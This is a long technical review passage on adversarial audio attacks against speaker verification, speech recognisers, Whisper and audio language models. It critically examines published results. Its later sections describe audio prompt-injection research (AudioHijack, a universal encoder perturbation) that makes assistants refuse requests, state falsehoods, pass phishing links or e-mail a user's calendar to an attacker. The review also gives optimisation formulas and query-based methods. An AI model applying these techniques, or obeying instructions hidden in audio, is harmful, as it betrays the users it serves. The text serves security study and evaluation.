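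Instead, the attacker reads the text aloud while a nearby loudspeaker plays only the perturbation. The sound has to work for any text, but it can be specific to one attacker's voice and one target. Zhang and colleagues first optimised it on 15 recordings of the attacker, using the verification loss, and then continued with an added penalty on its strength:

L = Σᵢ max( θ − s(F(xᵢ + δ), F(y)), −κ ) + γ · mean|STFT(δ)|

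F gives the speaker embedding, xᵢ are the attacker's recordings, y is the target's enrolled recording, and STFT is the short-time Fourier transform. The weight γ balances the attack's success against the perturbation's strength. The second term helps the speech recogniser because a weaker perturbation changes the recogniser's features less.

The attack succeeded 98.65% of the time between speakers of the same gender and 96.40% across genders when the perturbation was added digitally. In the same-gender tests, the penalty lowered the recogniser's word error rate from 32.33% to 19.43%, compared with 12.95% for clean speech.

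For the physical test, the researchers measured the echoes of a meeting room, placed a laptop near the attacker and set up a microphone 1.7 metres from the attacker. Three volunteers took part, but the detailed results cover two men, who took turns as attacker and target and read 15 sentences each. All of the roughly 30 attempts fooled the voice check. The word error rate rose from 11.42% to 14.97%, a smaller increase than random noise of the same peak amplitude caused.

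The replay detector was a bigger obstacle, letting through 67.7% of the recordings made with the live attack, compared with 37.7% of 45 adversarial recordings from earlier methods. The 100% success rate therefore applies only to the voice check, and the full system would have stopped about a third of the attempts. The attacker needed full access to the voice model. Zhang and colleagues did not ask listeners whether they noticed the sound from the laptop.

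### When the attacker sees only scores

FAKEBOB, an attack by Chen and colleagues, doesn't need access to the model's internals. It submits recordings to the system and uses only the decisions and similarity scores it gets back. It adds different random noises to the current recording, observes how each one changes the score, and estimates the gradient from the results. It then improves the perturbation step by step, as a white-box attack does, but needs many more queries to the system.

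The threshold is usually secret too. FAKEBOB estimates it by setting a goal slightly above the recording's current score, raising the score to that goal, and repeating with higher goals until the system accepts the recording. The accepted recording's score is a close upper estimate of the threshold. The error was at most 0.03 for five thresholds on an i-vector system, an older type that doesn't use a neural network to compute the embedding.

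The FAKEBOB attack made open-source systems name the chosen target as the speaker, or accept the recording as the target's, 99% of the time. For identification with an option to reject, the average signal-to-noise ratio was about 31.5 dB, so the perturbation had roughly 2.7% of the speech's typical amplitude. However, the thresholds were lenient, and in verification they let through about one in ten unaltered impostor recordings. Chen and colleagues found similar results with thresholds set at the equal error rate.

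Attacks that imitated someone of another gender took more work. On the i-vector system, these attacks needed an average of 140 rounds of queries, compared with 32 within the same gender. Zhang and colleagues also needed about twice as many optimisation steps across genders. The difference can disappear when the attacker has full access to the model. For example, Wang's masked attack was slightly less successful between women than from men to women.

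The best result against a commercial product was FAKEBOB's on Talentedsoft, a Chinese verification system that wrongly accepted only 0.15% of ordinary impostor recordings. The attack succeeded in all 100 attempts, averaging no more than 2,500 queries. A service could limit the number of queries, but Chen and colleagues note that the attacker can spread them out over time.

Microsoft's Azure service returned only a decision and a rough confidence level, so the attackers computed perturbations on their own model and hoped these would also fool Azure's. Azure's identification system named the target in 26% of cases when the perturbation had about 20% of the speech's power. Raising the perturbation to about 60% of the speech's power increased the success rate only to 34%.

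Azure's verification system rejected 190 of 200 altered recordings as too noisy and accepted one of the other ten. Chen and colleagues report this as a 10% success rate, but the rate across all 200 attempts is 0.5%. They suspect that the service measures noise before it checks the voice, which would hinder any attack that depends on a loud perturbation.

### Do people hear a different voice?

Chen and colleagues also played their recordings through loudspeakers. At one metre from an iPhone, the i-vector system identified every recording as the target speaker. The rate fell to 70% at two metres, 40% at four and 10% at eight. Steady background noise at 60 dB, slightly quieter than the played speech, reduced the one-metre rate to 57%. On Azure, 70% of the recordings worked at one metre, but the researchers tested only those that had already succeeded as files.

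These perturbations were much louder than the ones that only had to work as files. In an online listening test with 108 valid questionnaires, people reported noise in 10.7% of the originals and 20.2% of the quieter recordings, whose attacks didn't survive playback. They reported it in 84.8% of the recordings whose attacks did. The last figure is close to the 83% that Qin and colleagues found for masked transcription attacks designed for rooms.

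A listener who notices noise may still recognise the voice. Another 161 people heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. When both recordings came from one speaker, 53.7% of answers were "same" if neither recording was perturbed and 54.6% if one was. Listeners did much better when the speakers were different, with 86.5% of answers correct.

But the average combines quiet and loud perturbations, which gave different results. For recordings that still fooled the system after playback, which had louder perturbations, listeners answered "different" 54.0% of the time, compared with 42.2% for ordinary pairs. The louder noise may have made some people doubt that they were hearing the same speaker. The test included only three speakers, so their particular voices could also have affected the result.

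### Do the findings hold for current systems?

The basic weakness remains in newer networks when the attacker has full access. In *An Effective Energy Mask-based Adversarial Evasion Attacks against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition*, Park and Kim (2026) tried to stop two versions of ResNet34 and ECAPA-TDNN, a successor to the x-vector design, from recognising the speaker. The equal error rates rose from 0.01–6.38% to 42–44%, where guessing would give 50%.

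Their method confines the perturbation to the louder parts of the spectrum. They write in the conclusion that it targets the quiet parts, but their formulas do the opposite. This restriction raised PESQ to about 3.77, compared with 2.61 for the fast gradient sign method, although that method disrupted recognition almost as much in a single step. They did not test the recordings on listeners, and their PESQ is well below FoolHD's.

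Attacks that worked on one older model do much worse across current models. *DUAP* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested Xie's universal attack on six models and compared the results with those of its own attack. WavLM and HuBERT are large networks first trained on unlabelled speech. The system had 81 enrolled speakers and always named one of them.

| Model | Xie and colleagues: target named | Sun and colleagues: target named |
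|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 73.4% | 100% |
| ResNet34 | 2.8% | 100% |
| WavLM | 3.6% | 100% |
| HuBERT | 0% | 100% |
| x-vector | 1.3% | 100% |
| i-vector | 32.9% | 99.9% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 11.9 dB | −7.0 dB |

Sun and colleagues seem to have recomputed Xie's perturbation on ECAPA-TDNN, since it failed even on the x-vector design that Xie originally attacked. They computed their own perturbation on ECAPA-TDNN, WavLM and ResNet34 together, and it transferred almost perfectly to the other three models.

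That transfer required a lot of noise. The signal-to-noise ratio was −7 dB, which means the perturbation had about five times as much power as the speech. A program that estimates listeners' ratings gave the result 1.63 out of 5. Sun and colleagues base their claim of "superior imperceptibility" on a comparison with even louder attacks on transcription. Part of the noise was there to garble the words, so an app that checks a spoken text would reject such a recording even if it accepted the voice.

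Deployed voice authentication still decides by comparing a similarity score with a threshold, as *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes. The scores may now be easier to obtain than when Chen and colleagues tested Azure. According to *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), cloud services such as Azure and AWS often need to return detailed scores so that customers can set their own rules for different levels of risk. FAKEBOB depends on these scores, but the 2019 results for Talentedsoft and Azure don't show whether a current service would accept its quiet perturbations.

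Recent attacks on authentication no longer need to preserve the attacker's own voice. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025) starts with a clone of the victim's voice, made from as little as 10 seconds of public audio. It then alters the clone to get past a synthetic speech detector while keeping the features that the verification system matches to the victim. A successful login doesn't alert the victim, and nobody else has to hear the file if the attacker submits it directly, so hiding the perturbation from human ears gains the attacker little. Hiding it matters more to someone who wants to publish a recording without being recognised by a machine, because people are meant to listen to the recording.

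## Do the attacks survive loudspeakers, compression and unknown models?

In most of the attacks on speech recognisers described so far, the attacker had a copy of the recogniser, which received the altered file exactly as it was saved. In practice, a voice assistant picks up sound through a microphone, a website may compress an upload, and companies keep their models private. Any of these conditions can make a perturbation fail even if it works on the attacker's own computer.

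### What a room does to a sound

If someone claps once in a room, a microphone picks up the clap and then a series of fainter copies that have bounced off the walls and furniture. This pattern of delays and strengths is the room impulse response, r. Every sample of a recording played in the room produces the same pattern, so the microphone receives their sum:

y[n] = Σₖ r[k] · x[n − k]

This operation is a convolution, written x * r. An echo that travels 3.4 metres farther than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later, or 160 samples at 16 kHz. If the perturbation is −200 at one sample and +100 at the sample 160 later, an echo at half strength adds −100 to the later sample and cancels the perturbation there.

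The impulse response depends on the room's size and surfaces and on where the loudspeaker and microphone are, so the attacker rarely knows it. The loudspeaker and microphone also weaken some frequencies and add noise. The recording's start time matters too, because a shift makes the recogniser cut the sound into frames at different points from those the optimiser used.

### Optimising for many rooms at once

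Researchers who wanted altered images to work after printing and photographing had already met a similar problem. Their solution, expectation over transformation, minimises the average loss over many random distortions instead of the loss for one exact input. Qin and colleagues applied it to rooms:

minimise E[ ℓ(f(t(x + δ)), y) ], averaged over random rooms t

subject to max|δ| < ε

Here t(x + δ) is the altered recording after convolution with a room's impulse response, f is the recogniser and y is the target text. The optimiser cannot calculate the average over all rooms, so it draws a new room at each step. Over many steps, this favours changes that help in most rooms, because changes that help in only one tend to cancel out.

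Qin and colleagues simulated 1,000 rooms for the optimisation and another 100 for testing. They first shrank the cap on the perturbation until the attack worked in just one random room. Then they raised the cap by 300 units on the 16-bit scale and continued optimising until the attack worked in several random rooms at once. The masked version started from this result and added the masking penalty.

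They calculated the masking threshold from the original recording, without echoes, so they didn't have to recalculate it for every room. This works because convolution multiplies the strength of each frequency by a factor that depends only on the room. The carrier and the perturbation are therefore changed by the same factor, and a masked perturbation should stay masked. The argument is approximate because it assumes that most of the echo energy arrives within one 128-millisecond frame.

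The table combines their results for Lingvo with the listening tests described earlier.

| Attack | Exact target in simulated rooms | Clips in which listeners reported noise |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 66% |
| Masked | 0% | 23% |
| Built for rooms | 62.96% | 100% |
| Built for rooms and masked | 49.65% | 83% |

The noise figures come from two tests with different baselines, but this can't explain such a large gap between the attacks. The only attacks that worked in a simulated room were obviously noisy. Masking recovered some of the lost sound quality but lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points.

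Only 81% of the attacks built for rooms still worked in eight random rooms at once with the masking penalty added. If the 49.65% covers only those attacks, as the paper's wording suggests, the rate for all recordings would be about 40%.

In the same rooms, Lingvo transcribed only 31.37% of ordinary recordings without error, about half the success rate of the unmasked attack. Echoes therefore also disrupt the recognition of ordinary speech, but an optimiser can adapt a sound to them, which a person speaking normally does not do. Qin and colleagues did not claim success in a real room, and say that their examples "do not play fully over-the-air".

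### From simulated rooms to real ones

Yakura and Sakuma's attack worked through a real loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone in a meeting room, but only with phrases of two or three words. They attacked DeepSpeech with four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song by Owl City. A filter kept the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, where ordinary equipment reproduces sound well. The optimisation used 615 impulse responses from existing databases and added random noise to imitate background sound.

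For all six combinations of music and phrase, they found a version that worked in all ten plays through the loudspeaker and all ten over FM radio. They chose these versions from 500 intermediate ones, playing each ten times, which took more than 18 hours per combination. A version with a true success rate of 80% has about a 1% chance of passing all 20 plays, so with hundreds of candidates, a few may have passed by luck. A real attacker would also have trouble running 18 hours of tests in the victim's room.

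Yakura and Sakuma report the signal-to-noise ratios of the quietest attack that always worked by both routes and the quietest that worked at least half the time by both.

| Carrier | Target phrase | Always worked | Worked at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | hello world | 9.3 dB | 11.9 dB |
| Bach | open the door | 5.3 dB | 6.6 dB |
| Bach | ok google | 0.2 dB | 4.2 dB |
| Owl City | hello world | 11.8 dB | 12.2 dB |
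| Owl City | open the door | 13.4 dB | 14.6 dB |
| Owl City | ok google | 2.6 dB | 8.7 dB |

At 0.2 dB, the perturbation has almost as much power as the music. Accepting occasional failure makes the attack 2.6 dB quieter on average, which cuts its power by a little under half. The choice of phrase has a larger effect, and "ok google" needs far more noise than the other two phrases.

Including the impulse responses let Yakura and Sakuma use a much weaker perturbation. When they left them out and kept the filter and the random noise, the "hello world" attack still worked, but the perturbation needed more than twice the power of the music. That was 22 times the power the full method needed for the Bach clip and 36 times the power it needed for the Owl City song. Every other reduced version of the method failed.

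Longer sentences have proved much harder. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi used targets of four to nine words and 50 recordings of read speech. Qin and colleagues had added masking after making the attack work in rooms, but this method optimises for both from the first step. A neural network supplies eight new impulse responses at every step, so the perturbation is not optimised for a fixed set of rooms. The method also adds random noise and shifts the start of the recording, to keep the perturbation from depending on one division into frames.

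In simulated rooms, the transcripts had a word error rate against the target of 36.54% without masking and 26.44% with it. Attacks that did not account for room acoustics had an error rate of 100%. When Ettenhofer and colleagues played the recordings in a small office, half a metre from the microphone, the rates rose to 94.80% without masking and 97.40% with it. One table in the paper attributes the first figure to a different attack, but the text and two other tables support this reading. Some single words of the target were transcribed, but never the whole phrase. At three metres, the error rate without masking was 99.04%.

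With new impulse responses at every step, "Please open the door" worked in 86.16% of the simulated trials, compared with 46–48% for a fixed set of 128 and 14–18% for a fixed set of 32. In the office, the success rate was 0% for all of these attacks. A good score in simulated rooms, including Qin's 63%, is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work through a real loudspeaker. Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that the simulation lacked the distortions of the loudspeaker and microphone.

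They improved the attack by narrowing the range of simulated rooms. Their simulation originally used reverberation times (how long echoes take to die away) from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. They tried several narrower ranges in the office, and 0.4 to 0.5 seconds worked best. The word error rate for "Please open the door" fell to 74.82%, and 8.40% of the plays produced the exact phrase. Two of the 50 recordings worked every time and account for almost half of those successes.

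It's not clear that matching the simulated room to the real one helps in general. *Imperio* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) also included room impulse responses in the optimisation, for an attack on Kaldi. According to Ettenhofer and colleagues, that attack had a word error rate of 74.0% in an office, but became less accurate when the simulated reverberation was closer to the real room's. The two studies used different recognisers, rooms and equipment, so either finding could be specific to its set-up.

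Designing the attack to work in rooms also made it louder. In tests by Ettenhofer and colleagues, the average signal-to-noise ratio fell by 7.1 dB without masking, which means about five times the perturbation power, and by 3.5 dB with masking. The optimiser found a working unmasked perturbation in only 71.5% of cases, compared with 94.5% when it did not have to account for rooms.

### Noise and MP3

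A perturbation can stop working even without being played through a loudspeaker. When Carlini and Wagner added a little random noise to every sample of their altered recordings, DeepSpeech no longer returned the target transcript, although the same noise left the transcripts of ordinary speech unchanged. The attack shrinks the perturbation until it barely works, which leaves no margin for further change.

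An attacker can make a perturbation more robust by making it louder. To make theirs survive random noise at −30 dB, Carlini and Wagner again optimised over random distortions, which made the perturbation about 10 dB louder. Starting from their average of −31 dB, that increase would raise its peak from 2.8% to about 9% of the carrier's peak.

Surviving MP3 compression required a larger increase in distortion, about 15 dB, which would bring the peak to about 16%. Optimisation was also harder because an MP3 encoder rounds its values. A small change in the input usually leaves a rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Carlini and Wagner therefore used the straight-through estimator, which runs the real compression to calculate the loss but computes the gradient as if the compression had left the recording unchanged. Single steps may go in the wrong direction, but the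 errors average out over many steps.

These figures may understate how much MP3 compression weakens perturbations that rely on masking. The encoder keeps its rounding noise below the masking threshold, where a masked attack also puts its perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's 15 dB figure is for an attack without masking, so it doesn't measure this effect.

Telephone calls compress audio and also introduce static, lost data and irregular delays. *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, identified only one attack on clear speech that survived a telephone line. That attack was untargeted, so the attacker could spoil the transcript but not choose its words.

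### Searching with queries

Someone attacking a commercial recogniser usually has no access to its gradients, but can instead send it many altered recordings and learn from the answers. Genetic algorithms do this by starting with a group of slightly different recordings, keeping the ones that come closest to the target, and mixing and varying them to make the next group.

This is slow, because each answer gives much less information than a gradient does. Yakura and Sakuma report that an early version by Alzantot and colleagues could make a system that recognised single commands output a chosen word. Taori and colleagues combined the genetic search with estimates of the gradient to attack DeepSpeech, but could produce at most two words, even when DeepSpeech received the file directly. Their method also needed the recogniser's probabilities, which a service may not reveal.

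According to Abdullah and colleagues, such searches take hundreds of thousands of queries per recording. Commercial services charge for queries, and nobody had shown that the resulting recordings worked through a loudspeaker. FAKEBOB averaged no more than 2,500 queries against a commercial speaker verification system, but it only had to raise one similarity score.

Devil's Whisper, a 2020 attack on commercial voice devices, was far more efficient. According to Abdullah and colleagues, it needed about 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours, had access only to the transcripts, and worked at distances from 5 centimetres to 2 metres. They class it as an attack that uses gradients. Gradients for a closed system have to come from another model, so the attack's success depended at least partly on transfer.

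### Why a chosen sentence rarely transfers

An attacker who relies entirely on transfer needs no queries. This often works against image classifiers, but Abdullah and colleagues found that attacks aimed at a chosen sentence did not transfer even between almost identical speech recognisers. They trained nine DeepSpeech models with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. They then used Carlini and Wagner's attack on 98 recordings, with 11 target sentences such as "open the door" and "delete my messages".

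The attack produced 17,243 recordings that fooled the model they were made for. None of them made another model return the target transcript, even among its ten most probable transcripts. The result was the same when the other models had been trained with the same seed. A different attack, which aimed for high confidence instead of low volume, produced another 239,968 recordings, and none of those transferred either.

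Abdullah and colleagues attribute the failure to small random differences in how graphics processors carry out training, which give each model slightly different decision boundaries. This can't be the whole explanation, because image classifiers are trained on the same kind of hardware.

Their test with easier targets gives a better clue. For each recording, they used the transcripts that the model ranked second and third most likely as targets. If the correct text was "Mary had a little lamb", the second-ranked transcript might be "Mary belittled a lamb".

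| Target | Quiet perturbation | Loud perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Second most likely transcript | 6.5% transferred | 40% transferred |
| Third most likely transcript | 3.0% transferred | 31% transferred |
| Unrelated command | 0% | 0% |

Targets close to the original text did transfer, especially with a louder perturbation, so the same trade-off appears here as with rooms.

*Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) says targeted attacks are hard to transfer between models because the target is so specific. A common image classification test has ten possible labels, while five English words from a vocabulary of 170,000 can form about 10²⁶ sequences. As a rough illustration, if each character of the target independently had an 80% chance of surviving the change of model, all 13 characters of "open the door" would survive 5.5% of the time and all the characters of a 34-character sentence only 0.05%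 of the time, whereas an untargeted attack needs only one wrong character to succeed.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes that models have to be similar for an attack to transfer between them. It argues that the perturbations in Abdullah's tests fitted DeepSpeech too closely, and that a perturbation built to withstand noise is more likely to transfer. Its main example is CommanderSong, which hides commands in songs and transferred from Kaldi to the Chinese service iFlytek. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFlytek was using the same Kaldi model with some further training. They also note that the songs failed on DeepSpeech.

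The evidence partly supports both sides. The loud perturbations in the table transferred better, as the robustness argument predicts, but none of the quarter of a million high-confidence recordings did. Abdullah and colleagues overstate their case when they call CommanderSong the only optimisation-based attack to have transferred, since their own overview also marks Devil's Whisper as transferable.

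The recogniser's design may also affect transfer. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, cite earlier work on a single-command recogniser, which found that recurrent networks and vocabulary size were among the obstacles to transfer. DeepSpeech is recurrent, but many newer recognisers are not. *Watch What You Pretrain For* reports targeted attacks that do transfer between self-supervised recognisers, which learn from unlabelled speech before they see any transcripts. Abdullah's finding of zero transfer is therefore strong evidence about DeepSpeech but might not hold for newer models.

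### Private copies of public models

Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser on their own recordings and keep the result private. An attacker can still download the public version, and Abdullah and colleagues had already suggested that fine-tuning might change a model too little to stop attacks built on that version from transferring. *TransferBreaker* tested this in 2026 with four public models, each fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic.

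The attack was untargeted and sent no queries to the private models. It computed each perturbation on the public model, with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB. The average word error rate of the 12 fine-tuned models rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, and almost half the characters were wrong. The least affected model still had a word error rate of 68.4%. Even models fine-tuned on as much as 1,000 hours of speech remained vulnerable.

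Fine-tuning gave some protection, since the same attack caused an average word error rate of about 136% on the public models themselves. But a transcript with a word error rate of 92.6% is still useless, so keeping the fine-tuned model secret would not help its owner much.

This result is compatible with Abdullah's finding of zero transfer. A fine-tuned model starts from the public model's parameters, while Abdullah's models were each trained separately from scratch. The attack in *TransferBreaker* also only had to cause some error in the transcript, not produce specific words. That could help keep a recording from being transcribed, but it wouldn't let an attacker make a voice assistant open a door.

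### One sound for every recording

For a speech recogniser and a target text t, a universal perturbation is a single δ that works on average over many recordings x:

minimise E[ ℓ(f(x + δ), t) ], averaged over recordings x

This is the same idea as averaging over rooms. Carlini and Wagner left open whether such a sound exists for speech recognisers. If it did, an attacker could play it while other people were talking, and the recogniser would return the attacker's sentence whatever they said.

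The early successes were on much simpler systems. Abdullah and colleagues list a universal attack by Abdoli and colleagues that fooled five networks, but the networks recognised single words, and the attack needed full access to them. Abdoli and colleagues told the reviewers that they had not tested the attack over the air or on other models, and that they expected it to fail in both cases.

It is harder for a universal perturbation to produce a chosen sentence than a chosen speaker's name. Xie and colleagues could repeat a one-second sound because the order of events hardly matters to a speaker recognition system. To control a transcript, the sound has to suppress words the attacker has never heard and supply the target's letters in the right order, even though the attacker doesn't know when the person will start or stop talking. *TransferBreaker* cites a 2024 attack called CommanderUAP,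 whose title describes it as practical and transferable, so researchers have since claimed progress on full speech recognisers. An untargeted universal perturbation is easier to achieve, since it can disturb the speech at any point.

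## Are large speech models and audio language models also vulnerable?

DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo only turn speech into text. OpenAI's Whisper can also translate it, and was trained on about 680,000 hours of recordings in many languages. Its decoder writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the audio and the tokens before it. Lingvo's decoder works in a similar way, but Whisper's was trained on so much more text that it acts as a strong language model. If a perturbation spoils one word, the decoder may still infer it from the rest of the sentence, so it is reasonable to expect Whisper to be harder to attack.

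An audio language model combines an audio encoder with a large language model that follows instructions. The encoder, sometimes taken from Whisper, converts the recording into vectors, which the language model receives together with the user's text. Some models first replace each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so the sound arrives as tokens, much like words. The language model can answer questions about the recording, and some versions can also search the web or send e-mail.

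This lets an attacker aim for more than a false transcript. The recording and the user's request reach the language model as one sequence, so it may treat something in the recording as an instruction. Prompt injection is an attack in which a third party hides an instruction in material that the user gives to the model. In a jailbreak, the user is the one trying to get forbidden answers out of the model, and so has little reason to make the sound inaudible.

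### Sounds that change what Whisper does

Whisper's decoder starts from a few tokens that set the language and the task, either transcription or translation into English. The attacker in *Controlling Whisper* (2024) leaves these tokens unchanged and adds a short sound before the speech. The researchers optimised the sound on one set of recordings and tested it on another, where it made Whisper translate speech into English even though it was set to transcribe.

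*Muting Whisper* (2024) uses the same idea to produce an empty transcript. For a sound s and training recordings xⱼ, the attacker wants to

maximise ∏ⱼ P(first token = end of text | s followed by xⱼ)

Whisper's decoder stops as soon as it outputs the end-of-text token, so an attacker only needs to control one token to silence it. To silence DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner had to keep letters out of every frame. The attack sound plays before anyone has spoken, so it has to be universal and work whatever they say.

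Both attacks are white-box. The speech can't mask an adversarial sound that ends before the speech begins, so the attacker can't hide the sound the way Qin and colleagues hid their perturbations.

### Attacking speech as it happens

A perturbation computed in advance can't adapt to what a person is saying. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this by predicting the speech. Their system transcribes the first one to four seconds of a sentence and has Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, predict the next words. A small network then uses the audio and the text to produce a three-second perturbation for the speech still to come. They trained this untargeted attack with full access to wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised recogniser.

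At best, the attack raised the word error rate from 2% to 35.6%. That result is for a perturbation that is ready instantly, but the system took 0.6 seconds on average to produce one. The table shows the word error rate averaged over the different listening times.

| Attack | No delay | Delay of 0.5 or 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and predicted words | 27.9% | 18.1% |
| Sound only, same network | 15.6% | 15.6% |
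| One universal perturbation | 13.8% | 13.1% |

With a realistic delay, the text adds only about 2.5 percentage points. It's also unclear whether the text helps by predicting what the person will say. Replacing the predicted words with the recogniser's transcript of what the person actually said next lowered the average without delay from 27.9% to 17.9%. If the attack depended on knowing the next words, the transcript should have worked at least as well as the prediction.

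### False translations

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* describes white-box attacks meant to make Meta's Seamless models and NVIDIA's Canary output rude sentences such as "Are you insane?", whatever the speaker had said. A translation can express one meaning in many ways, so the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase each target sentence. They counted an attack as successful if the translation was at least as close in meaning to the target as the least similar paraphrase. This is an easier goal than Carlini and Wagner's exact match.

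The table shows results for two versions of Seamless with English as the output language. The peak limit restricts the size of the perturbation, presumably on a scale where 1 is the loudest possible sample.

| Peak limit | Seamless Large: successes | Seamless Medium: successes | PESQ for Seamless Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 52 of 60 | 57 of 60 | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 32 of 60 | 44 of 60 | 2.37 |

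These perturbations are probably audible, judging by their PESQ scores, although the paper calls them imperceptible. At the default limit of 0.1, the score is close to the bottom of the scale. Even the quietest version, which failed almost half the time on the larger model, scored lower than *TransferBreaker*'s hissing recordings, which scored 3.0.

Seamless represents sentences from different languages in a shared space of meanings, which helps the attacker. When the researchers optimised a perturbation only for English output, the model's Spanish translation had the target meaning in 22 of 60 cases. Optimising for English, Mandarin, German and French together, but still not Spanish, raised this to 55 of 60. The attacks also worked on Canary, but the researchers didn't test a closed commercial translation service.

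### One perturbation for any recording

*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) reports a universal perturbation that makes Qwen2-Audio, an open audio language model that uses Whisper's encoder, return a chosen sentence.

The researchers synthesised the target sentence as speech and ran it through the encoder. They then optimised a single perturbation to make the encoder's output for any recording resemble its output for the target sentence, using cosine similarity to compare the two frame by frame.

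The optimisation needs the encoder's gradients but no access to the language model. This could expose many developers to attack, because a company may build a private product around a public encoder. Leaving out the language model also halved memory use and made each step almost four times faster.

Ziv and colleagues optimised the perturbations on audiobook speech and tested them on 1,000 clips from each of three other sets of recordings. On average, Qwen2-Audio returned "Unlock the door" for 92.6% of the clips, "I will delete your data" for 91.5% and "Hey Qwen" for 72.8%. Random noise with the same peak limit never produced any of these phrases.

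The paper presents these sentences as ways to activate an assistant or give it commands, but the experiment only measured whether the model's transcript matched the target. The results don't show whether an assistant would act on a command, such as one to unlock a door. The researchers also tested only one language model and no commercial service, so it remains an open question whether the same perturbation would work on a private product with the same encoder.

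### Hidden instructions

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, did test whether an attack could make a model take actions. In their scenario, a user asks an assistant to transcribe a meeting or identify a piece of music, and an attacker has already altered the recording without knowing what the user would ask. They found only one earlier study of this kind of attack, which covered two models and used audible perturbations.

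Their attack, AudioHijack, makes the model begin its reply with a sentence or tool command that the attacker has chosen. A language model continues from what it has already written, so it may then carry out the instruction as if the user had given it. To make the attack work on requests they could not know in advance, the researchers optimised the perturbation over many requests, much as Qin and colleagues had averaged over rooms. They also steered the model's attention towards the recording and away from the request. On Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from the French company Mistral, perturbations optimised for a single request worked on 18–65% of new requests, depending on the target behaviour, while those optimised over many requests worked on more than 77%.

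The main tests covered 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the attacker had full access to each. The researchers tried to make the models claim that they couldn't hear the recording, refuse the request, state a falsehood, pass on a phishing link or adopt a strange persona. The average success rate across the models ranged from 84% to 94%, depending on the behaviour. Three commercial language models judged whether a reply showed the intended behaviour. Two of the attacked models sometimes stated the falsehood and then corrected it in the same reply.

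Three of the models could use tools, and attacks on them succeeded 79–96% of the time on average, depending on the task. The hardest task was to list the user's calendar entries and e-mail them to the attacker. Ultravox did this in 95% of trials, Phi-4-Multimodal in 83%, and Voxtral-Mini in 59%, because Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending the e-mail.

Success depended on how much of the recording the attacker could alter. In 97% of trials with a one-minute clip, altering one 15-second passage led Google's Gemma-3n to respond that it heard nothing. The rate was 58% with a ten-minute clip, but rose to 89% when 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip were altered.

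### Do the attacks reach commercial services?

Chen and colleagues also sent altered recordings to three models that Microsoft Azure and Mistral offer as commercial services. They had computed the perturbations on their own copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini.

| What the recording made the service do | Phi-4-Multimodal on Azure | Mistral's Voxtral-Mini | Mistral's Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
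| Claim it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are high for a transferred attack, partly because two of the services run the same models that the researchers had already attacked on their own copies, or closely related ones. Voxtral-Small is a better test of transfer because it has a different language model from Voxtral-Mini, with 24 billion parameters, though the two share an audio encoder. The attack worked less often on Voxtral-Small for every behaviour. The researchers also tested only recordings that had succeeded on their own copies, so the rates across all recordings would be lower.

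The researchers name the voice modes of ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of the technology but did not test either. They say that attacks still transfer poorly between families of models. The tests on Azure and Mistral therefore show that publishing a model exposes services built on it, but give little evidence about services whose encoder and language model are both secret.

All of these tests sent the service a sound file. Ziv and colleagues report that a 2025 attack by Sadasivan and colleagues, which used optimised background noise, also worked when played through the air. It could trigger commands or spoil a model's replies to other users.

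### Can people hear these attacks?

In the translation study's listening test, ratings fell as the perturbation became stronger. But the only comparison was with white noise, so the test doesn't show whether people could tell the altered speech from the original.

The other recent studies relied on limits and formulas. Xie and colleagues set the signal-to-noise ratio at 20 dB, which makes the perturbation's typical amplitude a tenth of the speech's. Ziv and colleagues limited each sample of the perturbation to 2% of full scale and showed that the spectrogram hardly changed. If the speech peaks at half of full scale, that limit is 28 dB below the speech's peak. In Vadillo and Santana's examples, listeners could easily hear universal perturbations at −35 dB, so Ziv and colleagues' perturbation may well be audible.

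AudioHijack disguises its perturbation as an echo by convolving short stretches of the recording with filters that resemble a room's impulse response, rather than by adding noise. For speech, Chen and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of 29.3 dB and a PESQ score of 3.16, compared with 22.2 dB and 2.23 for an ordinary additive attack that penalised the size of the perturbation.

But they compared their result with a version of the original recording that had ordinary reverberation added, so the echo itself doesn't count as a distortion. For the additive attacks, the reference was presumably the recording without the echo. This makes the comparison between the attacks hard to interpret, because someone who knows the original might notice the echo at once.

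A listener who hears only the altered version may mistake the echo for the sound of the room, which would be enough for most attackers. This is plausible but untested. The study had no human subjects, so the claim that the perturbations are "highly imperceptible to users" rests on formulas.

### Do scale and training data bring robustness?

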